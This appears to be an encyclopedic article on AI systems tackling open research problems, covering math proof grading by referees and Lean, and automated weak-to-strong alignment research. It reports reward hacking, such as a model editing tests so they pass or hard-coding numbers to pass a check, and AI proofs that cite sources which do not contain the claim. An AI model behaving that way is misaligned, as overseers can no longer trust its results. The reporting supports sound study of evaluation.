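# AI research assistants on open-ended problems with no known solution

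## Research problems with no answer to check against

An AI research assistant is a language model that does part of a scientist's work, from answering a question about the literature to running a project for days with little help. Much of this work concerns open-ended problems, which are research questions that have no answer key and require choosing an approach and deciding when the problem is solved. Developers mostly train and test language models on questions with known answers, so that a program can mark the output right or wrong. Research output must be checked in other ways, such as by a proof checker, a numerical score, a laboratory experiment, a panel of experts or another AI system.

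### Training and testing with an answer key

Reinforcement learning is training that makes outputs more likely when they receive a high reward. In a simplified version of one common recipe, a developer has a question, such as "How many positive whole numbers divide 360?", and its reference answer, 24. The model writes eight attempts. Three end in 24 and receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0. The average reward is 3/8, so each correct attempt is 5/8 above average and each wrong one is 3/8 below. The training program then makes the word choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. It does the same for many thousands of other questions.

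Only the last number counted. An attempt that factors 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 earns exactly as much as one that miscounts twice and lands on 24 by luck. Researchers call this outcome supervision: rewarding or marking only the final result. (Process supervision marks the individual steps instead.)

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) count training on automatically checkable rewards, such as numerical solutions and test cases for code, among the core drivers of recent AI progress. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, also mostly rely on answer keys, which have to be maintained. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its hard mathematics benchmark and removed 12 more, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

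But an answer key can only contain what people already know. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls human knowledge the natural ceiling of such tests, because a perfect score shows that a model can apply known techniques to solved problems, but not whether it could discover anything. Training has the same limit, since the recipe above can't produce a reward without a reference answer. Many research questions also wouldn't have a one-line answer even if somebody solved them. An open-ended task may have several acceptable results, and an output can satisfy some parts of the request while failing others, which a single mark of right or wrong can't express (*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, 2026).

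### Three situations

People say "no known answer" of three rather different situations.

Some problems have no known answer, but a proposed answer is easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists at every size divisible by 4. For about twenty years, the smallest such size with no known example was 668. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, who also credited Anthropic's model Claude, announced matrices at 668 and at the eleven other missing sizes below 2000. They gave no method, but others could verify the matrices without one because the check takes only a matrix multiplication, as Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) remark in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*,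 reports doing the check on a phone with about 20 lines of Python.

In other cases somebody knows the answer but withholds it from the AI system and makes sure that the system's training data did not contain it. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) does this with unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, and a program marks only the final answer. First Proof, a similar exercise in mathematics, has people assess whole proofs. In shadow evaluations, researchers with an unpublished paper judge an AI system's attempt at the same question. These tests let examiners check the system's work on a new problem against a known answer, but they can include only questions that people have managed to answer.

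Research problems are hardest when nobody knows the answer and there is no easy way to check a proposed one. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI agents did most of the research needed to decide whether a very capable future AI system is safe to deploy. Nobody can safely test the system in a setting where it could do serious harm. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or probes of the model's internal workings, and then have to judge how well the results indicate whether the system itself is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They argue that the research would therefore contain undetected errors, and could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment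 even if no AI system tried to deceive anyone.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three groups by how hard it is to evaluate. "Number-go-up" tasks, where progress shows in a score, are the easiest. Normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, is in the middle. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith puts a lot of the research on making AI safe in the middle group and is therefore more hopeful about it. The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is partly about how much research falls into each group and partly about whether people's good record of evaluating human science carries over to work by AI systems.

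*OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Evaluators assess partial progress as well as complete solutions, on the view that useful progress is often easier to assess objectively than one would expect for such open-ended tasks.

### When checking is easier than producing

A computer can check a grid of size 668 by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 150 million multiplications and can be done on any laptop. Finding the grid is much harder, because each of its 446,224 entries could be +1 or −1. Egan and colleagues found that four sequences of 166 signs almost entirely determine the announced grid, but even someone who had guessed that structure in advance would face 2⁶⁶⁴ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 200 zeros.

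Wang and colleagues call this difference the generator-verifier gap, and they built HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, around it. A verifier is any procedure, program, model or person that judges whether an output is good. HorizonMath's verifier is a program, so the benchmark uses three kinds of problem that a program can check: finding an exact formula for a number known only as a long decimal, building an object that beats the best on record, and finding an object that nobody has found before. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of 50 problems as of July 2026, works in a similar way.

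How hard an answer is to check depends on what comes with it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. With the factors, the check is easy. A claim can also be easy to confirm when its opposite is hard to confirm. Confirming a security hole in a program is usually quick once somebody points to it, but confirming that the program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack.

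Adamczewski (2026) observes in *OEIS Open* that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object for a simple program to test. Even when a program can test whether a proposed object meets the requirements, it can't show that no such object exists. A failed search may therefore mean that the AI system was too weak or that there was nothing to find.

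Proofs can be very long. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* (1985) put the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, at 15,000 pages. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, perhaps the most spectacular source of errors in mathematics is proofs that only a few people understand. Reading such a proof properly can take longer than many people spend writing a proof, so mathematicians have turned to proofs that a computer can check line by line.

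Outside mathematics, checking an answer may require an experiment, which could take a year. If an AI system proposes that a drug slows a disease, researchers can only find out by treating patients and waiting. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology lists collecting real-world data among the possible bottlenecks on automated research. If experiments take up half of a project's time, making everything else a hundred times faster doesn't quite double the overall pace.

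Nobody has a test for how important a problem is. Epoch AI asks mathematicians to rate its open problems, but Thomas Bloom, a member of its editorial board, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that tastes differ widely, including within the board. The ratings can also be unstable. Will Brian contributed the first problem in the collection that AI solved. He had tried and failed to solve it himself, and had rated it "moderately interesting", the lowest of four grades. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian planned to publish the solution. In July 2026, Epoch AI dropped the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough.

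Even a correct and important answer may not satisfy a researcher. Nechita's one serious complaint about the Hadamard matrices is that mathematicians can learn almost nothing from a giant grid of signs about how to find the next one. Checking the matrices took minutes, but Egan and colleagues needed a research paper to work out how they are built, and could still only infer parts of how the search had gone.

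### Scores that stand in for quality

When people can't measure what they care about, they use a proxy score, which is a number they can measure instead. HorizonMath does this for problems that ask for an exact formula for some number. A program checks whether the proposed formula agrees with the number to 20 decimal places, or fewer where it has fewer reliable digits. Agreement is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not proof. A model could also pass the check by having its program compute the digits instead of finding a formula. Wang and colleagues therefore show the models at most five significant figures and use a second language model to reject answers that contain hard-coded constants or numerical shortcuts.

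Tricks of this sort are called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the standard example, a developer rewards a model for code that passes a set of tests, and the model learns to edit the tests so that they always pass. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models, after learning to cheat in this way, also behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

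Unintentional errors in a verifier also matter. Epoch AI removed two problems, one of them about knots, from its collection in July 2026 because the verifiers it had written couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

Scores can still be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on optimisation problems without supplying the best solutions. They ran each program a model wrote, ranked its score against those of other attempts at the same problem, and gave most of the reward to the top-ranked attempts. The models also improved on ordinary programming benchmarks with exact answers, by 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points on average. Although the method depends on having a score worth raising, it achieved these small gains without any reference answers.

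### Judging work that the judge could not have done

Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that carries out a study in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes dozens of defensible choices and is expected to follow some unstated rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. An expert who sees only the finished paper may be unable to tell whether the agent broke that rule. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system. Two examples are amplification, which gives the judge AI help with parts of a question, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing answers.

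Researchers want methods that help people judge questions nobody can yet answer. They test these methods on questions with known answers because they need those answers to measure whether people judge more accurately. Suppose a judge gets 60 of 100 hard questions right alone, and 75 of 100 similar ones after reading arguments from an AI system. The experimenter needs the correct answers to calculate both scores, but must hide them from the judge so that the arguments have something to add. Without the answers, the experimenter could still record how confident the judge became, but a persuasive wrong argument raises confidence just as well as a sound one.

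Such a test can't establish whether the benefit carries over to questions without known answers. Those questions may be harder to judge than the ones people have managed to settle, in ways the test didn't cover.

### What a research assistant does today

In the simplest setup, a scientist types a question and reads the reply. The most complex setups use an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools, for example running code and reading the results. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. Adamczewski's scaffold for attacking open conjectures about number sequences is close to minimal, with a command line, a text editor, and a tool that reports the remaining time and money. Each attempt could last up to 72 hours. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44 out of 100, although most of these conjectures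 had probably received little attention before. In a longer experiment from AI as Normal Technology, agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate a research question and write a paper about it.

The stages of research are roughly choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and writing them up. An assistant may take on one of these stages or nearly all of them. Adamczewski's agents received a precisely stated conjecture and only had to prove or disprove it. People also gave the six-day agents their question, but the agents had to produce the hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and paper themselves.

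The division of labour between people and AI is often unclear. When a team used AI to solve another of Epoch AI's problems, about a polynomial with a particular symmetry, one team member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch AI at first listed that problem as solved by humans. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label for results that people reached by actively directing an AI system and would probably not have reached without it.

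## Mathematical proofs, checked by referees or by computer

Most open problems in mathematics call for a proof. To verify one, either an expert in the field has to read it or somebody has to rewrite it in a language that a computer can check. In 2026 mathematicians checked proofs by AI systems in both ways, first on questions whose answers the testers withheld and then on questions that nobody had answered.

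### Ten questions and no marks

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research under the name First Proof. They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had kept the answers off the internet and out of their talks. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that models now search the literature so well that a model that succeeds on a published problem may only have found the existing solution. The group encrypted its answers and released them on February 13, after giving everyone about a week to try the questions.

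The questions cover a narrow part of research. Most were lemmas, or steps toward a bigger theorem, and many weren't important enough to publish alone. Abouzaid and colleagues think most of the important work in modern mathematics is figuring out what the question is and building a framework for answering it. They did not try to test this part of the work.

They also had no marking scheme, so participants had to judge their own attempts. OpenAI ran an internal model, still in training, on all ten questions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of its proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had initially believed a sixth was too, but changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand parts of a proof after expert feedback, and for some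 problems picked the best of several attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, in the newsletter siliconreckoner, described this as strictly against the project's rules, although the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any.

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI models collectively solved at least six of the ten questions. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases nobody could tell how much of the work a mathematician had done.

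### Thirty referees

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help, and could use only publicly available models. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors first tried their questions on several public models, for up to 30 minutes each, and dropped two that turned out to follow quickly from published work. These models solved none of the remaining ten.

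About 30 experts then met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions. The organisers had given the solutions animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees couldn't tell which system had written them. Two or three referees read each one and chose among four grades, much as they would for a journal:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors, and they are easy to correct.
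- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing it would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** there is no clear way to save the strategy.

The top two grades counted as a pass. A referee who was unsure between minor and major revisions had to ask whether a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix the flaw without further review. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded lower than minor revisions, even if its writing or citations were bad.

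| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Of the individual solutions, 17 passed and 19 were rejected outright. The ranking is a little unfair to two systems, because ProofCouncil lost a problem to server errors at OpenAI and the Momus team reports that timeouts corrupted its run. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are scaffolds that call ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times, which helped surprisingly little. ProofCouncil solved one more problem than ChatGPT on its own, at 27 times the cost, and spent $951 on a problem in metric geometry without solving it.

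Referees repeatedly found that the systems proved routine facts in great detail but justified the hardest step with only a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that does not contain the claim. On the metric geometry problem, which Larry Guth contributed, ChatGPT deduced the answer from a theorem that was nearly the same as the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper does not contain it.

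That error was easy for an expert to spot, but others weren't. One problem was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and an infinitely sharp push at zero can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but at the crucial point it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

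Missing citations also make it hard to tell how much a system has done. Richard Schwartz proved a few years ago that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and he contributed a variant of that problem about a different kind of map. Three systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's proof. Two of them never cited his paper, though they reused its labels for points and lines. The UCLA system cited two older works on the subject, and a referee, presumably Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that anyone else might need years. The three solutions are therefore good evidence that AI systems can find and adapt a relevant proof, but weak evidence that they could have devised it themselves.

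All three passed under the grading rules. The organisers say a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author who copied as ProofCouncil did.

ProofCouncil also produced the most impressive solution of the batch, to the heat equation problem. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had taken four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313, differed from theirs, and included a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

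Another of its new arguments concerned weighted averages of coin flips. Each coin gives 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and there can be any number of coins. The question is for which *p* the weighted average is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. The claim fails at *p* = 0.4, because with three equally weighted coins at least two must give 1, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the claim for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed this link but proved the claim for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is any positive whole number, and for *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. The second family appears to be new. A program that compared ProofCouncil's answer with the contributors' would have marked it wrong, but the referees could see that it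 was correct and interesting.

Journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and First Proof had to pay its experts to finish in two days. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

### Nine out of ten

In October 2026, five systems attempted the third batch, ten problems whose known proofs ran to at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced on October 14 that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, had solved nine and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven on its own. Together, the five systems solved all ten. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. The systems solved more problems than in June even though the organisers allowed longer proofs, but part of the improvement could be because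 the new problems were easier.

This time referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and they could give negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which describes another AI system for mathematics, reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, a solution counted as correct from 0.5 upwards, and a missing solution scored zero. If a correct proof earned the full 1 and a wrong one −1, a system would gain on average only by submitting proofs that were more likely right than wrong. According to the same paper, Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the problems and got three of the other five right. Its submissions were no more reliable than those of GPT-6 Astra, which got seven out of ten. A system called MerLean solved four. Humanize,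 which used the open-weight model Kimi K3 (one that anybody can download and run), solved none, at a cost of about $2,000.

Citations had improved but were still poor. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

Human answers can be wrong too. While choosing the problems for the second batch, First Proof had an expert review each contributor's own solution, and contributors revised some solutions as a result. In TheoPhysEval, the test of unpublished physics problems in which a program marks only the final answer, models' answers exposed errors in the human answer key. When a model's answer differs from the key, the program can only report the difference, so someone who can judge the reasoning has to go through both derivations to find the mistake.

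### How Lean checks a proof

One alternative to a human referee is a model that has learned to grade written proofs, a form of process supervision. Another is Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Most Lean users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A check goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody writes the theorem as a Lean statement, using Mathlib's definitions.
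2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as a series of commands, for example to split the problem into cases or to apply an earlier lemma.
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the chain and accepts it only if every step follows one of a fixed set of logical rules.
5. On request, Lean lists the axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", but the omission then appears in this list.

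A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. The author also has to supply any "standard arguments" instead of only mentioning them.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes an attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, a well-known open problem. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long proof. A journal's reviewer declined to look for the error that such proofs almost always contain, and suggested writing the proof in Lean with the help of AI. Over months of work, Lean accepted the earlier steps, but to write the last one Fukui had to state a particular claim separately, and then saw that the manuscript did not prove it.

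Until recently, few reviewers would have given this advice, because formal proofs took so long. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After years of work, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" that it was correct but could not check all of its computations. In 2003 Hales started a project to formalise the proof, and it finished in 2014. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of the theorem in eleven days, in more than 13 million lines.

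### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., extended to complex numbers *s* where the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis was that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis matters because it gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

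Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean, but no paper. According to Fukui, the note says that Alpöge had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

No journal could have refereed the proof's 17 million lines, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after checking four things.

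They first confirmed that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis correctly. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had checked it carefully, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. It says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then *s* has real part 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Whoever checks a formal statement has to notice details like this.

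Dozens of people then compiled the whole library on their own machines without errors. The library could still have proved something that only looked like Mathlib's statement, because a changed definition somewhere in its many lines could have altered the meaning of the final theorem. To check this, members of the community put the original statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

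The last check was of the logic itself. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did several independently written checkers in different programming languages, used in case the kernel had a bug. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate run at the University of Waterloo, in which a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein had Claude Code run these checks, but published the scripts so anyone can repeat them.

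Mathematicians knew within about a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly any could have said why. That has started to change. On November 25 a rewritten version of the proof appeared with 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. As of late November, the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that the guide itself does not prove. One of First Proof's referees described a similar problem on a much smaller scale, writing that a correct solution had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

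### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for Lean, because people had written and vetted the formal statement before there was a proof. For many other problems, somebody has to write the statement first, and a small mistake can make it wrong. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so someone who stated the theorem for all natural numbers without excluding 0 would have written something false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could disprove that statement in a line, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof, but it would not apply to Fermat's theorem.

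In September 2026, mathematicians argued over a proof OpenAI had released about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the best-known open problems in mathematics is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI's proof, produced by a large swarm of agents, was that blowup can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. It came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one and who deserved the credit.

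A Lean check also doesn't show how much the result matters. The famous problem has no outside force, and mathematicians expect the version with a force to be much easier and find it less interesting. In November, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the version without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. The numerical part was still unreleased when the notes were written, so others could not yet rerun the whole argument.

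People must also judge whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had actually found existing solutions in the literature. Lean would have accepted formal versions of those proofs because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

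In October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems in one day. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

For a single paper, the authors can do the checking themselves. *Potential isotriviality of isocrystals and proper covers* (2026), a paper in algebraic geometry, gives an unusually clear account of who did what. In July 2026 its two authors proved a special case of their main theorem without AI. In September they asked ChatGPT to prove the general case, mainly to see what it could do, and its proof was both more general and simpler than theirs. They then checked every argument and reference, rewrote the text and took full responsibility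 for the paper, whose main argument came from the model.

### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI systems fail. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announcements of solved problems "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publish their successes and rarely say how many problems they tried. Outsiders often don't know the cost or how much a mathematician steered the search.

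To get a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of Erdős's questions, for their interest and difficulty. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human guidance and for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%), and the four other models settled none.

For its October release, OpenAI reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%, including problems for which it settled only special cases. Anthropic has reported that an earlier attempt by Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis failed but led to a different result about the zeta function. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined that result, and a third member of staff formalised it with Claude's help.

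In mathematics, a low success rate does little harm as long as the formal statement of each problem is correct. A developer can run a model on thousands of problems, use Lean to reject the bad proofs, and publish the rest. The successes of 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can find new and difficult arguments, and there is no obvious reason why this ability should be limited to mathematics. But the published proofs are reliable largely because Lean filtered out the bad ones, and Lean can't check a study in social science or an argument that an AI system is safe.

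The alternative is to have experts read every attempt. In June, First Proof had about 30 people spend two days grading 39 solutions, or roughly one and a half person-days per solution. At that pace, 4,000 attempts would take about 6,000 person-days. First Proof had also chosen questions that somebody had already answered, with short proofs, in fields where it could find specialists.

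## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, judged by a score

Experiments on AI models are easier to check than most research outside mathematics. A program can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring how well the model does, although no proof checker can verify that the method is good. In 2026 Anthropic used such measurements to judge agents doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

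### A weak teacher and a strong student

People can supervise a language model as long as they can tell whether its output is good. A future model might write a million lines of code that nobody can properly review. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with models that already exist. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger one stands in for the system that people can't check. The procedure has three steps:

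1. Train the weak model on questions with correct answers, then have it label new questions. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the strong model on those labels.
3. For comparison, train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels would outperform the weaker model rather than copy its errors. The strong model may already have much of the knowledge the task requires, in which case the labels only have to bring it out. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on standard language tasks it typically recovered about half of the performance difference between the two models. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

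The score for this problem is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as a fraction:

PGR = (strong model trained with the method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on true labels. If a new method brings the strong model to 75%, its PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A strong model that only matches the teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Luck affects the score more when the gap between 60% and 80% is smaller, because each percentage point of accuracy counts for more. Each point is worth 0.05 here, but would be worth 0.2 if the gap were only 5 points.

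Nobody knows the best method for training a strong model on weak labels, so the problem is open-ended. But experimenters who have the true labels can score any proposed method automatically, and they can hide those labels from whoever proposes it.

### Nine agents and five days

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a math solution is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat task.

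Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Each agent then got an isolated workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings, a shared store of code, and a server that returned a PGR for each submission. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the example above, the student's accuracy would be 64.6% at the researchers' PGR and 79.4% at the agents'.

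The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Still, $18,000 would be a low price for an improvement this large, if it holds up elsewhere.

### Why different starting points helped

The nine agents were copies of one model and read the same forum, so they tended to have the same ideas. To prevent this, the researchers gave each agent a different research direction, which was short and deliberately vague. One example, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 454*, was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without using labels.

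In a second run, nine agents without directions soon settled on a few kinds of idea, such as having the student train on its own predictions. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families and measured their variety as Shannon entropy. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. Variety collapsed quickly in this run but not in the run with directions. The undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study.

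Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full experiment, did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, which often ran a small test of an idea's main assumption before committing to a full training run. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also hurt performance, because many of them sounded sensible but didn't work.

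The evidence for vague directions comes from one team of each kind. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports a later experiment with seven teams of each kind, on making a model resist disguised harmful requests. It found no benefit from giving five agents five different human ideas. The teams given different ideas started with more variety but lost that advantage within about 20 attempts. The two experiments used different tasks and types of guidance, so the April result could be real, but it may not apply widely.

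### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. On the chat task it works like this:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of two replies is better. Repeat with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how much its answer varies.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, such as those where it is confident or where the strong model disagrees with it. Without correct answers to compare against, the program looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
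3. Use Bayes' rule to combine both opinions into a probability that each reply is the better one.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained model's opinions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and recalculate the probabilities. Do two rounds of training and recalculation in total.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The weight for A is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A's probability is therefore 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 61%, so the student learns that A is probably better even though its teacher chose B. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, B's probability would be 79%.

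The method can only correct the teacher if the strong model's own opinions are worth something before training.

### What limited the result

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods from the chat task on the other two tasks, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

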